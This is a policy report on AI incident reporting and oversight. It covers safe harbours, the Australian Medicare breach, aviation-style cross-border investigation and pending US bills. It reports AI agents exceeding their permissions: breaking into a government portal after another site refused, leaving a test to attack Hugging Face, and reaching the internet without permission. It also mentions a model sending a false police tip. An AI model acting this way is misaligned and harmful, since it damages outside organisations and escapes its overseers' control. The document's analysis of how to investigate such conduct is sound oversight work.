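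The exact threshold should stay confidential, because an attacker could use it to avoid triggering the alarm. The director's decision is embarrassing but reveals no technical secret, so the public report could add that a manager approved the change after a test had shown that the alarm would then miss about a third of unauthorised orders. A developer that edited the report itself would be tempted to treat both details as confidential, so the board should decide what to publish after hearing the developer's objections.

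Legislators could read the restricted version in closed session. A public-records exemption need not prevent this, and the Freedom of Information Act expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. In December 2018, a British parliamentary committee published about 250 pages of internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. A reading room where legislators can't make copies would reduce that risk.

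Restricted access also means that few people can check the investigators' work. Ezell and colleagues point out that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth. They suggest releasing part of the data publicly or sending regular reports on trends to an oversight body. Giving a few independent specialists access to the restricted evidence would be a better check on the analysis of a single incident.

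### The safe-harbour dispute

Confidentiality controls who can read a report, and a safe harbour limits what they can do with it. A safe harbour is especially useful for incidents below the legal reporting thresholds, because developers can choose not to report them. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts.

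The Frontier Model Forum argues in a May 2026 issue brief that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Its members' agreement allows recipients to use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum would generally keep near-miss reporting voluntary, because broad reporting duties could discourage early warnings. GovAI would require developers to report near misses, but it also wants governments to test safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.

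The best-known example is from aviation. In 1974, an airliner crashed into a hillside near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same hill. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

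NASA removes identifying details from each report and returns a dated identification strip to the pilot as proof of filing. If the FAA learns of a violation from other evidence, it can still record it but waives the penalty. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within 10 days, and the protection excludes crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*.

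Denmark's experience suggests that such protection can greatly increase reporting. In 2001 the country made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and protected them from punishment for what they reported. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) describes an increase from 15 reports in the preceding year to 980 in the first year. Because the duty and the protection began together, these figures can't separate their effects.

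The objection to a safe harbour is that victims and regulators may lose evidence. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, its case would depend heavily on OpenAI's logs. A safe harbour that covered everything a developer submitted would let OpenAI stop Hugging Face from using the most damaging records just by reporting them. There is also less reason to be lenient with a large company than with a pilot who admits a mistake.

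Legislators can meet much of this objection by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 does this for cyberattacks. Litigants can't use a company's required report as evidence or demand documents that the company created solely to prepare it, but they can still obtain the original logs. Regulators can't base enforcement on information they got only from the report, but they can act on the same facts if they learn them elsewhere.

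A safe harbour can also depend on how the company responds to the violation. The FAA has a separate voluntary disclosure programme for airlines and other companies. It waives civil penalties if the violation was inadvertent and the company stopped it at once, reported it promptly before the FAA found out, and agreed to a lasting fix. For AI developers, the conditions could include preserving the evidence and telling any victims.

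Such conditions only help if the regulator enforces them. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used the FAA's programme to disclose that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline kept flying the aircraft for several more days. FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. Having an independent body receive the reports, as NASA does, reduces the risk that a regulator becomes too friendly with a company, but that body can't check a repair unless it also has the power to inspect.

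*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages as long as they participated in good faith. This could discourage a company from joining for the publicity and then reporting nothing, but someone would have to judge its good faith without knowing what it had left out.

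Legal protection alone won't make companies candid. Serbu (2015) reported that when the White House proposed liability protection for sharing information about cyber threats, the Department of Homeland Security conceded that companies would not automatically share it. A company may still fear bad publicity or the loss of customers. The best case is therefore for a limited safe harbour that covers prompt reports of near misses and accidental breaches and does not affect compensation for victims.

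### The November liability advice

On 12 November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. An unnamed official described those terms to Bloomberg, as relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The official said agencies' existing standards for acting against companies after such incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

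Accounts differ on who would benefit from the advice. Shorouk News presents it as an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents, which would be a sharp change from the Force's warning to developers a month earlier. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as relief for companies whose defences an AI-powered attack had overwhelmed.

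Geller's reading is probably right. CNA, citing a statement by an administration spokesperson, lists two separate topics at the meeting: national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and ways to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller also quotes a reference to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which fits the victim of an attack much better than the developer of the attacking agent. Even in the Shorouk News account, the official refers to "companies", and the narrower reference to AI companies is the article's own wording.

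On this reading, the advice gives OpenAI no relief for what its agents did to Hugging Face. A developer might still benefit if somebody used AI to attack its systems. The advice doesn't bind state attorneys general or stop victims from suing, and a federal agency could decline to follow it.

The 12-month limit creates some uncertainty. A company attacked in October 2027 might not face a regulator's decision until 2028, and would need to know whether the date of the attack, the report or the decision counts. Unstable protection has already caused trouble in cybersecurity, where CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) found that weaker liability protections had strained trust between government and industry. The 2015 information-sharing act, which protects companies that monitor their systems and exchange warnings, was due to expire in December 2026, a month after the Force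 met.

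## What happens where no public authority can oversee the developer?

Sovereign oversight means supervision by a state authority that has legal power over the developer. It can be missing because the developer's own country has no body empowered to investigate, or because an agent does its damage in another country, whose authorities have little power over a foreign company. In the United States, several agencies can demand documents from OpenAI, but none has a duty to investigate an AI incident and publish the causes. Congress could give an agency that duty by statute, but Australia's parliament can't, so Australia faced both problems when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

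### The Medicare incident

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the country's health statistics institute, then broke into a Services Australia portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

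| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in UTC) | The agent opens the non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
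| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the incident and another four to report it. A 15-day deadline running from discovery, like California's, would have expired by 27 August. On the Australian side, nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. A reporting law should therefore name a recipient who reads messages at any hour and knows whom to call.

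OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or other personal information. Services Australia checked its own logs against this account. Those logs could help show what the agent did on the portal, but only OpenAI had the training records and the agent's written reasoning, which might explain why it kept going after the first site refused it.

The government also wanted some control over the news. On 18 September the agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. This is a reason to leave decisions about publication to a board that is separate from both the affected agency and the developer.

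### What could the Australian inquiry compel?

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which has 12 members from both houses of parliament, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses and demand documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can punish contempt by fining a company up to A$25,000 or imprisoning a person for up to six months.

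These powers work on people and records in Australia. No American court would enforce an Australian committee's summons, so the committee had no practical way to make Sam Altman appear in Sydney after he declined. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Other parliaments have had the same difficulty. In 2019 a Canadian committee summoned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, but two less senior colleagues attended instead. The British committee that published Facebook's sealed documents in 2018 got them because the man who had them was visiting London. The Australian committee had more power over Kwon once he was in Sydney, and could probably have ordered him to answer a question. But doing so would have given the next executive a good reason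 not to leave California.

OpenAI voluntarily gave the committee an apology and some useful facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned to notify people even with partial information. There is some evidence of this change. The week before the hearing, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

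Kwon's explanation of the four-week wait is hard to check. On 23 November, after a senator asked for them, the government released emails and text messages from Australian officials. These record the officials' response day by day, but they can't show who at OpenAI decided to wait or what that person knew.

The Australian Federal Police have stronger powers than a committee, but they didn't use them. They told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australia therefore failed to learn some things because of its own choices, and better powers over foreign companies wouldn't have changed that.

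### What has Australia proposed since?

The government ran its own "rapid review" alongside the parliamentary inquiry. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*, issued on 24 September, gave the department the lead and made Services Australia, the affected agency, one of its partners. The main question was whether the government's laws and information-sharing arrangements were adequate. The terms did not include finding out why the agent had behaved as it did. The review was also not the work of an independent board, since Services Australia was helping to assess a response that included its own.

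On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the recommendations follow from the evidence. Several are also easy to accept, such as Recommendation 3, which asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits.

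Ministers went further the same day, announcing that they would legislate for a new AI safety regulator and six duties on frontier companies, including rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of models. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement left open which companies the law would cover, what would count as an incident and how quickly a company would have to report it.

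The parliamentary committee had recommended similar duties in a letter of 12 October. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the government was accused of vetting the letter and that one senator was worried about interference. A parliamentary inquiry isn't automatically independent of the government whose agencies it is examining, especially when a government member chairs it.

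In late November the committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations. They include clear deadlines for incident reports, a standing parliamentary committee on AI, and evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could not use a company's compulsory report to penalise it, but they could still penalise it after an independent investigation. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the evaluation requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

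Evaluators of this kind could have seen the agent's logs in August, when OpenAI found the breach. Their terms of access would have determined whether they could tell Australia. By convention, the Australian government will respond formally to the committee's report, but OpenAI has no duty to do so. Draft laws are due in early 2027.

### How aviation divides an investigation between countries

Airliners cross borders, so governments had to decide who investigates when a foreign aircraft crashes. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where the accident happened, called the state of occurrence, must open and lead an investigation, though it can delegate some or all of the work to another country.

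After an aircraft accident, the countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft can each appoint an accredited representative, usually an investigator from their own board. These representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and see all relevant evidence. They can bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. They normally have 60 days to comment on the draft report, and the state leading the investigation must either amend the report or, if the representatives wish, attach their comments. A country that receives a safety recommendation from another has 90 days to respond, the same deadline as under EU aviation law.

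Ethiopia, for example, led the investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX crash near Addis Ababa in March 2019, which killed all 157 people aboard. It sent the flight recorders to France because it lacked the equipment to read them. The NTSB took part for the United States, where Boeing had designed and built the aircraft, and Boeing's specialists advised the NTSB. Ethiopia could therefore draw on Boeing's expertise without having to force an American company to cooperate.

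The investigators didn't agree. The NTSB accepted that the aircraft's flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down, but thought Ethiopia had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. Ethiopia did not include the NTSB's full comments in its report, so the NTSB published them itself. Annex 13 can't make two countries agree on a cause or follow every rule, but it gives both enough evidence to explain publicly why they disagree.

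### Which country would do what for an AI agent?

| Role under Annex 13 | Meaning in aviation | Medicare incident |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Where the accident happened | Australia, whose portal the agent entered |
| State of registry | Where the owner registered the aircraft | None, because there is no international register of AI models |
| State of the operator | Where the airline has its main office | United States, because OpenAI was running the agent |
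| State of design | Home of the company responsible for the design | United States, home of the model's developer |
| State of manufacture | Home of the company responsible for final assembly | Arguably the United States, though a model has no separate assembly stage |

The United States would fill three of the five roles. The roles would be split more evenly if a customer had been running the agent. Suppose a German insurer uses an OpenAI model to process claims, and the agent breaks into a Brazilian hospital's system. Brazil would lead, Germany would supply the insurer's instructions and records, and the United States would explain how OpenAI trained the model.

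The analogy fails mainly because the United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI. Ethiopia's investigators had an American counterpart, the NTSB, that already knew how to work with Boeing. If Australia had asked for an accredited representative, the United States would have had nobody suitable to send. An international agreement on roles would therefore achieve little until the main developers' home countries had their own AI investigators.

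Evidence held abroad is another obstacle. Australia had the portal's logs, but the more revealing evidence was in OpenAI's systems, so it would have needed a right to request evidence from abroad. That right matters much less after a crash, because the country leading the investigation usually has the wreckage and foreign investigators have to come to it.

Notification would also have to run in the opposite direction. Under Annex 13, the state of occurrence notifies the others. Australia didn't know there had been a breach, so the developer or its government would have had to tell it. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, is a better model. It requires a country where a nuclear accident happens to promptly notify other countries that the radiation may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

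Unlike an aircraft crash, a single test of AI agents can cause damage in many countries. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. If dozens of countries investigated separately, their investigators would all want the same logs. Under Annex 13, the state of registry leads the investigation of a crash on the high seas. The closest equivalent for AI would be the developer's home country, which is best placed to get the evidence but may also want to protect a valuable company. The affected countries would need a right to take part and to publish their disagreements, as the NTSB did.

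### Ways to reach a foreign company

The strongest method available now is to set conditions on access to a market. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and providers of general-purpose models from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model. If the same incident happened on a European website, the Act's exclusion for research and testing might well apply.

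Australia could avoid this gap because its ministers want to regulate frontier companies that want to operate there. If parliament attaches the reporting duty to the company, the company would have to report an incident even if it involved an unreleased model being tested in California. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, the committee also wants companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to them.

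A country's influence over a developer depends on how much the developer wants to operate there. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. The project gives Australia something to withhold, but it also gives ministers who want the investment a reason to be lenient.

Two data-protection cases show that a company's interest in a market can affect whether it complies with regulators there. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. Several European authorities have each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, €20 million or more, but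 they have struggled to collect the fines. Data-protection law would not have helped much with the Medicare breach, since the agent apparently opened no personal information.

Criminal law has a different weakness. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data covers acts abroad that have a result in Australia, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, which is also the difficulty under the main US hacking law. Recommendation 8 of the rapid review is to explore an offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia has had a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery since 2024. An AI version would focus the case on the company's precautions, though a court would still need evidence from the United States to judge them.

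Police can request such evidence through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government collects evidence for another's criminal case. A review group that President Obama appointed estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. An agreement in force since 2024 lets Australian authorities send some orders directly to American communications and data-storage companies. ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, told a parliamentary committee that these orders "may facilitate access to data from overseas artificial intelligence companies", according to ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026). But the orders are for serious crime and national security, so a board investigating only why an agent had misbehaved probably couldn't use them.

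### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI, Axios reported. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

Such a channel could be very useful in the first hours after an incident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect an American intelligence operation. Quickly telling Beijing that it wasn't one could prevent retaliation, even if nobody yet knew why the agent had done it.

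But the US government can only explain what it knows, and without a federal reporting statute it could receive an urgent question from China before the company had told it anything. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between governments doesn't give either country's investigators access to a developer's records, so an inquiry into the causes would need a separate agreement.

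### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the strongest government bodies for testing AI models, but it has no statutory power to demand a model or its logs. It examines some models before release by agreement with their developers. The institute could count the unauthorised actions in its own test runs because it had the records. If a similar incident happened in a developer's own tests, the institute would have to ask the developer for the records.

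No general UK law requires a frontier developer to report a serious AI incident. Companies must tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours about a personal data breach that puts people at risk, and some essential services must report cyber incidents. If an AI agent opened non-personal statistics on a British health website, the developer would probably have no duty to tell anyone.

The UK could face this problem as either the affected country or the developer's home country. If an OpenAI agent entered a British system, the UK would be in Australia's position. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so if one of its agents damaged a system in Australia, the Australian government would look to the UK for an investigator, and no British body has a duty to provide one.

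The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A reporting duty could be a much smaller law, and the institute already has staff who could interpret the reports. But developers volunteer their models for the institute's tests, and they might become less open if it also collected evidence for a regulator. Another body should probably receive the reports, as NASA receives reports from pilots, with the institute advising on them.

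## What review boards have been proposed for AI, and what would each change?

Two bills before the US Congress would create a federal board to investigate AI incidents. Several others would make developers report incidents to a government department, or let a department order them to shut a model down. None had become law by the start of December 2026, and all will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then.

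Members can reintroduce the bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and President Trump could veto whatever passed. A board would therefore probably need Republican support.

### A separate board or a board inside CISA

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September. The president would appoint the board's five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the board could subpoena witnesses and would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would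 also look for gaps in federal oversight, so it could criticise other agencies. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would require the board to publish its findings and recommendations.

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill has rules on membership, conflicts of interest and access to information, but the article does not mention subpoena power. Luttrell did not run for re-election, so another member would have to reintroduce the bill in January.

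Neither board could regulate companies or assign legal liability. They differ most in independence. A board inside CISA could start sooner, because CISA already has analysts, secure offices and contacts in industry. But CISA also defends federal networks and helped write the October practices on control incidents. If an attack succeeded because CISA had given poor advice, the board would have to criticise the agency it belonged to. The NTSB had a similar problem until Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would also have placed investigators inside DHS, which runs CISA.

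The ROOT CAUSE board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, though the bill also calls for published selection criteria and regular congressional oversight, as ExecutiveGov notes. The NTSB, by contrast, must investigate civil aircraft accidents. A vote makes sense for a small board that can't investigate everything, but it also lets members avoid a case that would embarrass the government or a powerful company. Outsiders could at least use the published criteria to see when the board had passed over an incident that met them. Congress could also require an investigation whenever an AI agent enters another organisation's systems without permission.

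Both bills focus on cyber incidents, which leaves out some of the cases from 2026. The Anthropic model that sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police did not have to break into anything, and neither did the one that filed incomplete visa applications. A board for control incidents, as the October practices define them, could investigate all of these cases.

The summaries of the two bills also do not mention any duty for companies to respond to recommendations. Without one, a developer could continue as before without responding to a critical report. Congress could add a clause like the one in European aviation law, which gives every recipient of a recommendation 90 days to reply.

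Markey's bill would add a voluntary, anonymised system for organisations and individuals to report near misses. It resembles NASA's programme for pilots, but anonymity would be harder to achieve. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, while perhaps a dozen people know about a particular AI test, so removing the reporter's name may not hide their identity.

A bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. NIST's director, the commerce secretary and CISA's director would choose its members. The board would focus on testing models before release, so it wouldn't replace a body that investigates incidents.

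### Bills that rely on reports

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require reports without creating a board. It would apply to developers whose models the secretary of commerce considers a significant risk to national security or public safety. They would have to report within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that a reportable incident has happened.

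The bill's reporting threshold is much lower than that of the state laws. Developers would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to report certain dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to speed up attacks on critical infrastructure, before anyone had used them.

A near miss counts only if something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented serious harm. Suppose an agent finds a password for a water company's control system and tries to log in. If the login fails because the company happened to change the password that morning, the developer would probably have to report the attempt. If the developer's filter blocks the login, this clause wouldn't apply, although the developer might still have to report the attempt as unauthorised conduct. The rule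 limits the number of reports, but the government would learn less about safeguards that only just worked.

Each report must give the date of discovery and whatever the developer knows about the causes, including any safeguard that failed. The developer must send further reports as it learns more. The required contents don't expressly include the date of the event, whereas California's form omits the date of discovery.

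Under Moran's bill, Congress would also learn of incidents earlier than state legislatures do under the state laws. The secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. For other incidents, the bill oddly starts a 30-day deadline from a supplemental report, so Congress might never hear about a less urgent incident if the developer filed only once.

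The ten leaders would learn that an incident had happened but might not get an independent account of why. The secretary could issue subpoenas and investigate, but only to enforce the reporting law. An investigator could therefore ask when OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents' behaviour, because that affects the reporting deadline. The company could more easily resist a question about whether managers had pressed staff to keep a test running.

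The bill includes a limited safe harbour and provides that submitting a report does not waive legal privilege. A developer that missed the deadline could owe up to $2 million for each day it was late, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The FRONTIER Act is broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would require incident reports within 72 hours and create a public registry of the largest frontier developers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, would report every year on whether the firms that audit AI developers remain independent of them, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

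*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) partly follows the wording of California's definitions, but three of its four triggers for a report require no harm, according to the LessWrong post. The triggers include stolen weights, loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk. A developer would therefore have to report a loss of control even if nobody died or was injured, which California's law does not require.

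Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. That month, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act.

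A smaller bill would set up a voluntary programme at NIST for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their models, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*. The programme could help developers fix known flaws, but a vulnerability report need not explain an incident.

### Powers to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a powerful AI system. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Moran two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and report covered incidents within 15 days. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries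 an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

Incidents that could lead to an order to stop a system include loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). The bill would also preserve forensic records (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu), which would help later investigators. But stopping a system doesn't explain why it failed, so a developer could fix the wrong cause and restart it.

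Its coverage may also be too narrow. The law applies to a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model released in March would have earned nothing the year before, so unless the department treated successive models as one system, the newest and most capable ones could be exempt for months.

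The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a similar power. The department could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reports. It could do so while a developer is still building the model, before any commercial release.

Another bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, comes closer to making recommendations binding. The NSA would review powerful models before release, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Congress could give a post-incident board's findings similar force by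 letting a regulator withhold approval until the developer had dealt with them.

### Two proposals from outside Congress

In *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime* (March 2025), Alejandro Ortega proposes a government agency that could investigate an incident and require changes. A developer would first prepare a "national security case" explaining why its system was safe enough to deploy. It would then have to notify the agency of any incidents, and the agency would help decide how to change the developer's safety and security procedures.

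Having one agency both investigate incidents and order changes avoids the wait between a board's recommendation and a regulator's decision. But the agency might later have to investigate the failure of its own remedy, and engineers could be less open with investigators who can impose expensive changes on their employer.

More than one agency could carry out GovAI's September 2026 recommendations on near misses, data preservation, tracing and safe harbours. The pending bills contain most of these ideas, but no single bill combines them. Moran's bill includes near-miss reports and a safe harbour, Lieu's covers record preservation, and the two board bills provide for investigations. Tracing gets the least attention. The AI INSIGHT Act, which House Republicans introduced on the same day as the ROOT CAUSE Act, would make federal agencies identify and monitor the AI agents on their own networks.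 It would have done little to help Hugging Face, a private company that needed to know whose agents had broken in.

### The Hugging Face attack under each design

The dates below assume each proposal had been in force in July 2026. Unless otherwise noted in the table, they are counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

| Proposal | Is the attack covered? | Who investigates? | When is the first report due? | Who must answer or act? |
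|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Probably, but it may depend on whether Hugging Face is critical infrastructure | The board, using subpoenas | No deadline described for the developer | No response duty described |
| ROOT CAUSE board | Probably, if a majority votes to take the case | The board | No deadline described for the developer | No response duty described |
| Moran's reporting bill | Probably, if Commerce had designated the models | OpenAI; Commerce can check compliance | 27 July, or about 2 June for the first signs | OpenAI must send updates |
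| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | OpenAI; Commerce receives the report | 23 July | OpenAI, if Commerce orders a suspension |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, because it excludes structured testing | Nobody under the bill | None | Nobody |
| Ortega's agency | Partly, because his scheme covers deployed systems | The agency | After OpenAI identifies the incident | OpenAI must change its procedures if told to |

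The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited the attack as a reason for the bill, but an identical event apparently wouldn't trigger its emergency powers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Removing that exclusion would not be enough to cover the attack, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never offered to customers.

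Excluding some tests makes sense because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in controlled conditions, and a duty to report every successful test could discourage them from testing. But the exclusion should end once an agent affects a real outside system, because the developer has then lost the control that made the test safe.

Moran's bill draws this line better. It excludes conduct only if an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior" was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the conduct did not indicate how the model would behave when deployed. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to test attacks on known flaws, but did not ask the agents to leave the test. The company could argue for a broad reading of "such behavior", but the bill also covers dangerous cyber capabilities in a separate clause that has no testing exclusion.

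The bill might also have led to a warning before the attack. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. If this counted as unauthorised access, the company would have had to report it by about 2 June, more than five weeks before the break-in. The June alert could have required another report by 4 July. But OpenAI's senior responders did not know about all these signs, and the bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's.

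An early report would not necessarily have stopped anything. Someone at the Commerce Department would have needed to recognise its importance and persuade OpenAI to investigate before continuing. The bill lets the government use reports to prevent risks, but it does not expressly let the secretary halt a test.

Markey's board would be better at finding out why OpenAI kept going. It could question the people who responded to the June alert and those who restarted the tests in July, which the outside review at OpenAI did not do. It is less certain that the board could take the case. Johnson describes it as covering federal systems and critical infrastructure, while ExecutiveGov describes it as also covering other private systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. The US government counts information technology among its 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so Hugging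 Face has a reasonable claim to be covered, but a developer wanting to avoid a subpoena might contest it. The bill should cover any break-in by an AI agent, whoever the victim is.

### Should federal law displace state law?

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Labour groups, civil society organisations and AI safety advocates objected, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The FRONTIER Act replaced the three-year clause with a ban on "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

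Supporters of the bill want developers to follow one set of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored it, contrasted its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. One federal form would be quicker to complete during an emergency, and staff in one office could compare every incident. But state rules vary less than "patchwork" suggests, since California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition and differ mainly in deadlines, recipients and audits.

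Opponents want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Trahan moved to this position on 19 November, when she published a summary of changes that would displace only less protective state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would also reject a federal ceiling. Moran's bill has no general clause displacing state law, but it would stop states from using information in a federal report to regulate the developer.

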